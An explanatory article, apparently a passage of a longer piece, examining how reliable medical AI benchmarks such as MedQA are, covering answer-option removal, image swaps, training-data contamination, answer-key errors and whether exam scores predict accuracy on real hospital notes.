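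Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest loss, used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options, when it was in reasoning mode, and 530 without them. But a change like this can't explain the general fall in scores, because Qwen 3.5 35B, one of the two added models, ran with its reasoning mode off and still lost 30 points.

The Polish results are mixed. With answer options, MedGemma 27B scored 60.0% and Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model behind it, scored 59.2%, but on the open questions MedGemma was 3.5 points behind. Meditron3-70B, a newer relative of the 2023 Meditron model, trailed the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B by ten points with options but led it by one point without them. Greater dependence on the options may therefore be specific to MedGemma, or to how it was run, rather than a general effect of medical training.

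### Taking away only the correct option

Researchers can also replace only the correct answer and leave the other choices unchanged. In the kidney infection question, option B would change from "pyelonephritis" to "none of the other answers". A model that can diagnose the infection should still choose B, but one that selects the closest match will probably choose cystitis.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. In March and April 2025, they tested six models on both versions of these questions and asked each model to reason step by step.

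All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 answers, though the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how many. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that drops from about 80% to 42% after such a change would be unreliable with patients, whose illnesses often don't fit a familiar pattern.

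A flaw in this test is that "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. A model's score therefore depends partly on how readily it picks that kind of option, which may seldom have been correct in the exams it learned from.

Lasik and colleagues made the same change to thousands of Polish exam questions, so that "none of the answers is correct" became the right answer. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on the unaltered questions from the Polish medical finals and 61.0% on the altered ones. That was the highest altered score of all 21 models, ahead of Qwen3.5-122B, which fell from 88.3% to 52.8%. On the English version of the exam, MediPhi fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. It apparently tended to choose "none of the answers is correct" in Polish, so its high score there is not good evidence of medical reasoning.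 Adding questions in which that option is wrong would show which models just tend to choose it.

Written reasoning seems to help a lot with these questions. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 81% to 43% when Bedi's team let it reason. In the Polish study, where the software mostly restricted closed answers to a letter or a number, its score fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English medical finals. The two studies used different questions, but the model's starting scores were almost the same.

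Lasik's team also rewrote questions whose options combine several answers. A typical one lists numbered statements about a disease and offers choices such as "1 and 3" or "2 and 4". In the altered version, the model has to list the true statements itself and gets credit only for the exact set. On questions of this kind from the Polish medical finals, Qwen3.5-122B scored 84.0% in the original format and 62.8% in the altered one.

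Guessing is much harder in this format. A blind guess succeeds 20% of the time with five options, but only about 7% of the time with four statements, which can form 15 different sets. Some of the lowest scores look like formatting failures. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored 41.3% on the English exam but 2.6% in Polish, which is below chance for four statements.

On the altered questions with closed answers, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 47.0%, compared with 77.3% on the originals. OpenBioLLM-70B, which Saama advertised as outperforming GPT-4, averaged 26.7%, down from 57.4%. The study didn't test any of the flagship commercial models, so it can't show how their scores would change.

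### Changing the wording

Patients say "Tylenol" or "Advil" where a textbook uses the generic names, acetaminophen and ibuprofen. A doctor treats a brand name and its generic name as the same drug, and a question about liver damage from an overdose has the same answer whether it uses "Tylenol" or "acetaminophen".

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in existing exam questions, including MedQA's, and left the cases otherwise unchanged. Physicians matched the brand names with the generic ones. The researchers tested both open-weight and proprietary models. As the title indicates, the swap hurt performance more than they had expected. This alteration is harder to criticise than removing the answer options, because the marking stays the same and every question still has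 one correct letter.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the wording of the case. An earlier version of the Polish test included a sample answer to show models the expected format. Lasik and colleagues noticed that some models then favoured the letter in the sample, so they removed the sample, shortened the instruction and, where possible, had the software accept only valid answers.

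On the same exam questions, Meditron3-70B's average score rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. On the English medical finals, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 2.4% to 78.5%. The 2.4% is far below chance, so it must mostly reflect answers that the scoring software couldn't use. The strongest model's score barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.1%.

The new instructions also reversed the order of two Polish models. Bielik-11B led the much larger PLLuM-70B by more than 15 points under the old instructions but trailed it by about a point under the new ones.

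A fixed set of altered questions eventually has the same weakness as the original set, because developers can train their models on it. Pan, Jian and colleagues (*Nature Health*, July 2026) instead propose "dynamic red-teaming", in which the tests keep changing to find ways to make a model fail. MCML (2026), some of the researchers' own institute, says the method can reveal weaknesses that fixed tests miss.

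### Taking away or swapping the image

Nori and colleagues found in 2023 that a text-only version of GPT-4 correctly answered 70 to 80% of the practice questions that referred to an image, even though it never saw the images. The simplest explanation is that the written case often contains enough information to settle the answer. For example, if the text describes a smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, the chest X-ray adds little.

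Researchers at Microsoft later studied this systematically with models that do accept images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, which pair a short case with one or more images. Eric Horvitz, a co-author of the 2023 GPT-4 study, is also an author of this one. The researchers ran six models with the images and again without them:

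| Accuracy (%) | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

GPT-5's score on the *JAMA* questions fell by less than four points without the images. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan or a photograph of a rash.

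The next experiment used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Often the text was only "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would get about 35 right, or 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 right, or 37.7%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was marked as wrong even though a doctor should do the same when the image is missing.

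The prompt told the models to reply only with an option, which did little to encourage objections from the other models, so guessing was not a fault. However, their guesses were correct almost twice as often as expected by chance, which needs explaining.

Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The more they replaced, the worse GPT-5 did without the images, until its accuracy fell to 20%, the level of chance. With the images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to reject when the model has the image. The text-only result suggests that the original set of options helped GPT-5 pick the right answer. Perhaps examiners tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, or perhaps the models had seen those options together before.

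When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's text-only score rose by about five points. The model seems to have ignored the new option and guessed among the other four, although the researchers had expected that a model without the picture might choose "Unknown". Guessing blindly among four options instead of five raises the expected score from 20% to 25%, so a gain of about five points is not very surprising.

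Reordering the answer options changed scores less. Out of 175 questions, GPT-5 got ten fewer right after the reordering when the images were left out and eight more when they were included. Either change could be due to chance.

In the most demanding experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. They see the drops as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

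When only the image was changed, GPT-5 switched to the newly correct option about half the time, which it could hardly have done without using the picture. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero.

Models also rely on the written case when they give a diagnosis in free text. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got 10.6% of 1,260 diagnoses right from the images alone. Adding clinical information about the patient raised that to 24.0%, although it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Radiologists want that information too, so the improvement is not a flaw in itself. But the models often justified their diagnoses by the patient's symptoms or age and mentioned nothing specific in the image, even when the clinical details were vague. Gemini 2.0's descriptions of the images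 fitted its diagnosis 95.6% of the time, whether or not the findings it described were there, so a doctor reading them would have trouble telling real findings from invented ones.

The Microsoft stress tests appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Topol (2026), a cardiologist, announced them, called the models "not ready" and named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among those tested. These models were arguably out of date by then. Other researchers published comparisons that same month with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models did better than older ones in the stress tests themselves. With the images present, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the NEJM questions.

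The reply is reasonable about the models, and nobody should quote GPT-5's figures as the state of the art. But it is a weaker defense of the tests. If a model can answer most of the *JAMA* questions without the images, a newer model that scores higher on them may still be no better at interpreting images. The evidence on answer options is more recent. GPT-5.6 Luna had been out for about two months when its score fell 24 points with the options removed.

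## Prior exposure to the questions and errors in the answer keys

A model can also choose the right option because it was trained on the question. Copies of MedQA, answers included, are easy to find online, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so the training data very probably includes some of these questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model can lose a mark for giving the medically correct answer. These problems didn't matter much when models scored 50% on MedQA, but they do now that the best four score about 94 to 95%, less than a point apart.

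### Practice questions and leaked questions

MedQA and MedMCQA each include a training split, which developers may use to train a model, and a test split, which they should keep for the final measurement. Google used the training split this way when it fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA. Contamination occurs when the test questions themselves appear in a model's training data.

Training and test questions can overlap by accident. *MedPRMBench* (2026) describes a test of medical reasoning built partly from MedQA and MedMCQA. Its developers kept the original training and test splits separate but still had to remove nine questions that appeared in both.

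The only direct way to check whether a model was trained on the exam questions is to search its training data, and for a proprietary model only the developer can do that. Outsiders can send prompts and read the replies. With an open-weight model, they can also see the probability the model assigns to each token, which helps because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to new text.

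Even that often isn't enough. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three statistical detectors on 25 models and got the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. One of the better detectors compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model wasn't trained on, and tests whether the suspect ones are more predictable overall. On seven medical models, including MedGemma and Meditron3, it missed the MedQA training questions in all seven and detected the MedMCQA training questions in four. It correctly cleared the test questions every time, but this is weak evidence that it works, because a detector that never flagged anything would get the same result.

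Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a model like medllama3-v20, the small one at the top of the leaderboard copy, saw the exam questions in training. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace disclosure of the training data.

### Searching the training text

Google had PaLM 2's training text, so Singhal and colleagues could search it for the exam questions. They counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any training document. That is about 85 words, most of an average MedQA vignette. They left the answer options out of the search because their format and order vary too much between websites.

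| Test | Overlapping questions | Accuracy on the other questions (%) | Accuracy on overlapping questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 85.3 | 91.7 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21%) | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 74.1 | 66.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 55 of 265 (21%) | 88.6 | 87.3 |
| Medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48%) | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Anatomy | 37 of 135 (27%) | 82.7 | 89.2 |
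| Professional medicine | 79 of 272 (29%) | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| College biology | 60 of 144 (42%) | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| College medicine | 47 of 173 (27%) | 78.6 | 91.5 |

Med-PaLM 2 did better on the overlapping questions in six of the nine tests. Only the MedMCQA difference was statistically significant, at 4.6 points with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 7.7. If the model had done no better on the 893 overlapping questions in MedMCQA than on the rest, its score on that test would have been about one point lower. On MedQA, the 12 overlapping questions would account for less than a point of its score even if the model had answered all of them from memory.

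The overlap is largest in the six MMLU subsets, which make up two thirds of the nine-test average that Saama and the leaderboard use. Other developers collect text from much the same web, so the average probably gives the most weight to the questions most likely to have appeared in training data.

The search can miss a translated or reworded copy, or one with a typo in the middle. When Singhal and colleagues shortened the required match to 120 characters, the overlap rose to about 11% for MedQA and 56% for medical genetics, though the differences in accuracy stayed similar. Some of the extra matches may be stock phrases, since vignettes report pulse and blood pressure in nearly the same words.

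More importantly, the researchers couldn't reliably tell which training documents contained the answers as well as the questions. Reading a question without its answer shouldn't help a model much. If only a few of the 893 MedMCQA questions came with answers, a large benefit on those few would look small in the average.

### Asking GPT-4 to finish the question

Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 using only its output. They gave it the first half of a question, had it write a continuation as long as the second half, and measured how closely the continuation matched the original text. They counted a match as near-exact if fewer than 5% of the characters differed.

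The prompt for the invented patient with the kidney infection might stop after "burning urination, then fever and". Any good model could continue with "flank pain", which usually comes next in such a case. A model that reproduced the rest of the case word for word would almost certainly have been trained on it.

When tested for memorisation, GPT-4 never reproduced even half of the missing text from the official USMLE practice material. On SQuAD 2.0, a widely copied reading test, it reproduced 17% of the questions with 99% overlap. This shows that the method works when a model has memorised the text thoroughly.

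Nori and colleagues say that a negative result proves little. A model can recognise a question it has seen before, and produce the remembered answer, without being able to reproduce the question's text. They also report no result for MedQA, the public test behind most claims to outperform GPT-4. Most of the official material was behind a paywall, so it was less likely to leak.

GPT-4's scores offer some indirect evidence against leakage. With five examples in the prompt, it scored about five points higher on the official, paywalled questions than on four-option MedQA. If leaked questions had accounted for much of its MedQA score, it should have done worse on the paywalled ones, unless those were much easier.

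In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a similar test on twelve models. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions, once naming the dataset, MedQA, and once saying only that it was a medical exam question. A model that had memorised MedQA should do better with the name. On a scale of 0 to 100, average similarity to the real ending was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim endings were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without it.

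Models mostly fail to complete even questions that have been online for years, which casts doubt on the common use of completion tests to show that a model has not seen a text. *MedFact* (2025), which introduces a Chinese medical fact-checking test, treats models' failure to complete its texts as strong evidence that they had never seen them. The models may well not have seen these texts, since the test was new.

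### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. Their model judge then assessed whether each new question asked for the same thing as the original. By that measure, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%.

A quarter may overstate prior exposure, because a model can often use the answer options to work out a question it has never seen. Given "cystitis, pyelonephritis, a kidney stone, a strained muscle", it might write a question asking for the diagnosis in a woman with fever, flank pain and white-cell casts, which would count as a match. The test can also miss real exposure. If the options were four percentages, even a model that had read the question many times would have almost nothing to identify it by.

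To look for signs of memorization, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. The prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, which weakens this evidence against memorization.

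The twelve models averaged 88.4% on questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the gap was 14.5 points (62.9% against 48.4%). On its face, this suggests that the models benefited from having seen the questions before.

Easy questions could produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, most medical students know that the phrenic nerve supplies the diaphragm, and a list of nerves that includes "phrenic" makes the question itself easy to guess. A model will tend both to answer such a question correctly and to rebuild it, whether or not it has seen the question before.

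To remove this effect, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question in their supplement. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the question as for those that hadn't, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to reflect which questions are easy, and is little evidence of what the models remember.

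The reconstruction results also put a rough limit on how much of the models' accuracy recognisable exposure could explain. For every model, most questions were ones it answered correctly but could not rebuild, ranging from 56% for Llama 3.1 8B to 71% for Qwen 3.5 9B. If the questions Qwen 3.7 Plus could rebuild were removed, its accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 88.0%.

A larger model's advantage over a smaller one from the same company doesn't seem to come from familiar questions either. In all six pairs, the larger model was less likely to rebuild a question that only it got right than one of its questions in general. But the questions that only it got right are also harder, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 7.4-point gap.

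Prior exposure could still raise scores in a way that none of the three tests detects. The search of the training text and the reconstructions both suggest that exposure adds a point or two, which is far too little to explain most of a 90% score but about the size of the leads that developers advertise.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The same twelve models reveal a good deal about the quality of the questions:

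| Test | All twelve models correct | Some correct, some wrong | All twelve models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 668 of 1,273 | 593 (47%) | 12 |
| MedMCQA | 395 of 1,000 | 557 (56%) | 48 |
| PubMedQA | 286 of 500 | 172 (34%) | 42 |
| MedBullets | 99 of 303 | 199 (66%) | 5 |
| **Total** | **1,448 of 3,076** | **1,521 (49%)** | **107** |

Nearly half the questions no longer distinguish between any of the models, from Llama 3.1 8B up to the leaders. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that most of a test's questions have become too easy to show differences between models.

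On 94 of the 107 questions at the other end, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on one answer that the key marks wrong. If the models lacked the knowledge, their answers would probably vary more. Some of the questions have garbled options or refer to a missing figure. Others require a debatable choice between "yes" and "maybe". One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a disability scale, is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. The key's answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

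Some answer keys also contain outright errors. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from the MedExQA test, in a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key lists the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the correct answer is the trigeminal nerve, which moves the jaw muscles. A model that chose the glossopharyngeal nerve would gain a mark, and a reader might reasonably suspect that the model had seen the key.

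Agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 keys: the 107, another 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor had no access to the models' answers or to the group each question came from, and it answered each question before judging the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, checked every objection.

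After both rounds, 65 of the 107 keys still looked faulty, as did 60 of the 445, but none in the group of 60 did. The auditor rated 18 of the 65 as plainly wrong and one as outdated. The other 46 were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good.

Dropping all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied. This is limited evidence that the ranking is reliable, because every model missed 65 of those questions, so only the other 60 could have changed the order. The audit also relied on a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking, and no clinician has yet confirmed the results.

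### What physicians found in MedQA

Google had physicians check the whole MedQA test set for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper that introduces its Med-Gemini models. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged its answer key and noted any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly drew three of these ratings for each question and counted a fault only when all three agreed.

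On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. Another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. In total, roughly 94 of the 1,273 questions were faulty. Someone who knew all of medicine would lose marks on the 37 or so questions with wrong keys and score about 97%, so the best models, at 94.7%, have little room to improve.

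Dropping the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so it must have chosen the answer in the answer key on most of them, roughly four in five. Guessing well when a figure was missing would explain some of this. Familiarity with how MedQA's examiners think, or with the key itself, could explain more. When the researchers accepted majority votes instead of unanimous ones, accuracy rose to 92.9%, but they had to discard up to 20.9% of the questions.

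Other clinicians have disagreed with the key more often on hard questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions, most of which a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. On 97 of them, neither of two clinicians arrived at the keyed answer. The key may have been wrong, or the questions may simply have been difficult. The clinicians had trained in the UK, where some standards of practice differ, and they could see GPT-4's answer, which was usually incorrect.

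The other tests have similar problems. Singhal and colleagues attributed most of Med-PaLM 2's remaining PubMedQA errors to unreliable labels, which may be why scores there have barely changed since 2023. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reviewed 100 questions in each MMLU subject. In virology, only 43 were sound, and 33 had the wrong answer in the key. Virology isn't one of the six subsets in the medical comparisons, but the result shows how many errors an unchecked set of questions can contain.

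### What this does to a one-point lead

One point on MedQA is about 13 questions, and about 37 questions probably have wrong answers in the key. Suppose two models do equally well on the other 1,236, but the first matches the wrong key on 20 of the 37 and the second on 7. The first model then scores one point higher because it gave more of the wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

Faulty questions could easily affect the comparison between Med-Gemini and GPT-4. Google announced a new best score on MedQA when Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. That lead is about a dozen questions, and Google's own paper identified about 94 faulty questions in the same test. Med-Gemini may well be the better model, but a 0.9-point lead on this test can't establish that.

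Corrections to an answer key are more likely to reorder a ranking when the models' scores are close. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, is an extreme case. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second once researchers had revised them. A 20-point lead on MedQA would remain after any plausible set of corrections.

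Truong and colleagues also offer a way to find bad questions without having experts check every one. On a sound question, models that do well on the whole test should succeed more often than models that do badly. If the reverse happens, something is probably wrong with the question or its key. They used patterns like this to pick out questions from nine tests, one of them medical, and experts found clear flaws in up to 84% of the questions picked. The method can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, so it would have missed the 107.

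### Private and regularly renewed questions

Developers can't train on questions and answers they can't see. MedMCQA already has a test set with secret answers, but developers mostly report scores on its public validation questions, which are more convenient. Testing a proprietary model still requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Outsiders also can't find errors in an answer key they never see, so a private test needs a trustworthy owner who checks it at least as carefully as Google's physicians checked MedQA.

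Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend combining a private question set with new questions released on a published schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training data ends. They also suggest running the reconstruction test before release and rewriting any question that several models can reconstruct. The publication dates are the most useful part, because a model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data.

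However, scores on new questions can't be compared with scores on old ones, and outsiders can't run Med-PaLM 2 or GPT-4-base on the new questions. A developer who wants to claim better results than these models has to use the old public tests, where prior exposure is most likely.

Harder questions leave more room for scores to improve, at least for a while. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 96.0% on MedQA and 44.7% on the text questions of its own, newer test. The drop doesn't show that o1 had memorised MedQA, since the new questions are meant to be much harder. Expert reviewers also had to correct hundreds of problems in the new questions and answer options before release, including 399 cases of options that didn't apply.

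Newer answer keys also need correcting. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations whose original answers came partly from GPT-4. An automated auditor marked 279 of the 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors. In one case GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the program that added up a coma score counted one item twice. Physicians then ruled on disputed answers, and the researchers published the recalculated answers. Anyone reporting a MedCalc-Bench score now has to say which version of the key they used.

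## Whether exam scores predict performance on real patient cases

Even with every faulty answer key corrected and proof that no model had seen the questions, a MedQA score of 95% would fairly measure how well a model answers MedQA questions, but it wouldn't show how the model does with hospital patients. Finding that out requires testing the same models on both.

### How psychologists check a test

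Psychologists face the same problem with depression and intelligence, which they can't measure directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that people who test medical AI should borrow psychologists' methods. Their main example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures how depressed a person is.

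Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts an outside result. For a depression questionnaire, researchers can check whether psychiatrists also diagnose depression in people with high scores. For MedQA, the outside result would be a model's accuracy on real patient cases.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions represent the whole subject. A 1982 study found that a depression questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered two, and left out agitation. A medical exam with fifty questions on heart attacks and none on prescribing would also fail to represent its whole subject.

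A depression questionnaire has construct validity if it really measures depression. Its scores should then agree with other measures of depression, and shouldn't just reflect how tired a physical illness makes people. Similarly, if MedQA measures diagnostic skill, better diagnosticians should score higher on it, and a new prompt shouldn't raise a model's score by nearly six points, as it did for Med-PaLM 2.

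Many psychologists now treat criterion and content validity as evidence for construct validity. On this view, researchers validate a particular use of a score rather than the test itself. For example, MedQA scores could be good enough for choosing which of ten models to study further but useless for deciding whether one of them should treat patients.

Medical educators have checked whether licensing exams predict performance in practice, for example by comparing doctors' USMLE scores with their later professional success. But those studies are about doctors, who also learned to question and examine patients in medical school. A language model can learn the facts from text without learning those skills.

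### What a record contains that a vignette omits

An examiner would have chosen every detail in the vignette of the invented 24-year-old with the kidney infection, but her hospital record would be much less tidy. It might open with a triage nurse's note about back pain, followed by an outdated medication list copied from an earlier visit and a recorded penicillin allergy that may have been a childhood rash. Most of her blood results would be normal. The pregnancy test might not be back yet, and nothing would mark the urine result as the one that matters.

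Real records are also much longer than vignettes. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, assembled records for 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. The records contain 138,788 laboratory results, about 58 per patient, and an average of two and a half imaging reports per patient.

According to *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a test can come closer to practice by using more realistic background information or a more realistic question. For the invented patient, a tester could replace the vignette with her full record, or replace "Which of these four diagnoses is most likely?" with "What should we do now?", and either change makes the task harder.

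Alaa and colleagues used software to pick out the medical concepts in MedQA questions and in real clinical notes, and found far more in the notes. They also sorted both into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, which is a gap in its content validity.

### MedQA questions matched to hospital records

To test criterion validity, Alaa and colleagues paired each MedQA question with ten real cases from a large academic medical center. They classified the question's correct answer as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its standard medical code. They then searched for ten doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the section headed "Assessment and Plan". For the invented patient, they would look for ten notes in which a doctor had written "pyelonephritis" in that section.

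The main measure, α, is the probability that a model is correct on a real case given that it answered the matching MedQA question correctly. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, α is its accuracy on the 6,000 notes that go with those 600. An α of 1 would mean that whenever a model answered a MedQA question correctly, it was also correct on all the matching cases.

The last column of the table, which is an addition to their results, gives each model's approximate accuracy on the notes for the questions it got wrong. It follows from the other three figures. For GPT-4, 0.28 = 0.29 × 0.71 + x × 0.29, where x is this accuracy, so x is about 0.26.

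| Model | MedQA | Real notes | α (question right) | Real notes, question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse on the notes than on MedQA. Part of that drop probably comes from the lack of answer options, since removing them lowers scores on exam questions too.

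The models also ranked differently on MedQA and on real notes. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score and the highest score on the notes, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and second to last on the notes. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but for these seven models it is about −0.06, which is close to zero. Without GPT-4 it rises to about 0.18. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

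Within each model, exam answers did predict performance on the notes to some extent. Alaa and colleagues point out that α is not much higher than a model's overall accuracy on the notes, but the overall figure includes the cases counted in α, so this comparison understates the effect. JSL MedLlama was correct on 49% of the notes when it had answered the matching question correctly, and on only about 18% when it hadn't. Some of that gap may exist because certain diseases are easy to recognise in any form. Even so, a correct MedQA answer was a useful sign that JSL MedLlama knew something about the condition, though it still got about half of those real cases wrong.

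GPT-4's low score is the hardest to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the real notes. Alaa and colleagues report a "notably high" rate of non-response without giving a number. If GPT-4 had answered only 60% of the notes, for example, its 28% overall would mean it got 47% of those right, about level with Llama 3. Its 71% on MedQA is also well below the 78.9% that Nori and colleagues measured with a plain zero-shot prompt, so the setup Alaa and colleagues used may have lowered its scores.

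The matching was also crude. A note that mentions pyelonephritis in its plan could be about a young woman with a first infection or an elderly man with a kidney transplant. If the answer to a question is a drug, the matching patient may have been taking it for years, and the note may give no reason to choose it. Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest that clinicians develop a better definition of similar cases.

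In the paper's text, GPT-4 ranks first on MedQA, but in its table PMY MedLlama scores higher. The paper also lists Saama's OpenBioLLM among the models tested but gives no result for it. Neither problem affects the main finding, since PMY MedLlama also scored below Llama 3 on the real notes.

Alaa and colleagues propose that each hospital test whether scores on a public exam predict a model's accuracy on its own patients. The hospital would publish only the result, so it wouldn't have to share patient records. Developers could then choose exams that had predicted accuracy in hospitals like the ones they want to sell to.

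### Evidence that exam scores do carry over

A much larger comparison, *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025), found a clear relationship between MedQA scores and performance on clinical tasks. It collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks, and compared how the models ranked on each task with how they ranked on MedQA and 14 other tests. MedQA had the highest average rank correlation of the 15 tests, at 0.59. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship.

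Another of their measures, Kendall's tau, was 0.52 for MedQA. Ignoring ties, that means the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs of models, since (1 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76. Random guessing would be right in 50% of pairs.

The strength of the relationship depended on the task:

| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
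| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Most of the clinical evaluations that Kim and Yoon call "real-world" were also tests. About 39% of the 702 results came from clinical vignettes, 23% from quizzes and 16% from board examinations, and two thirds of the results were for multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with board examination results, which is not very surprising because both are medical exams, and 0.54 with vignette results. The study provides much less evidence on whether MedQA scores predict performance with patients' records.

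Much of MedQA's predictive power may also come from the models' general ability. GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, the same as MedMCQA, which has thousands of medical questions. HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. The likely explanation is that stronger models tend to do better at everything, including medicine.

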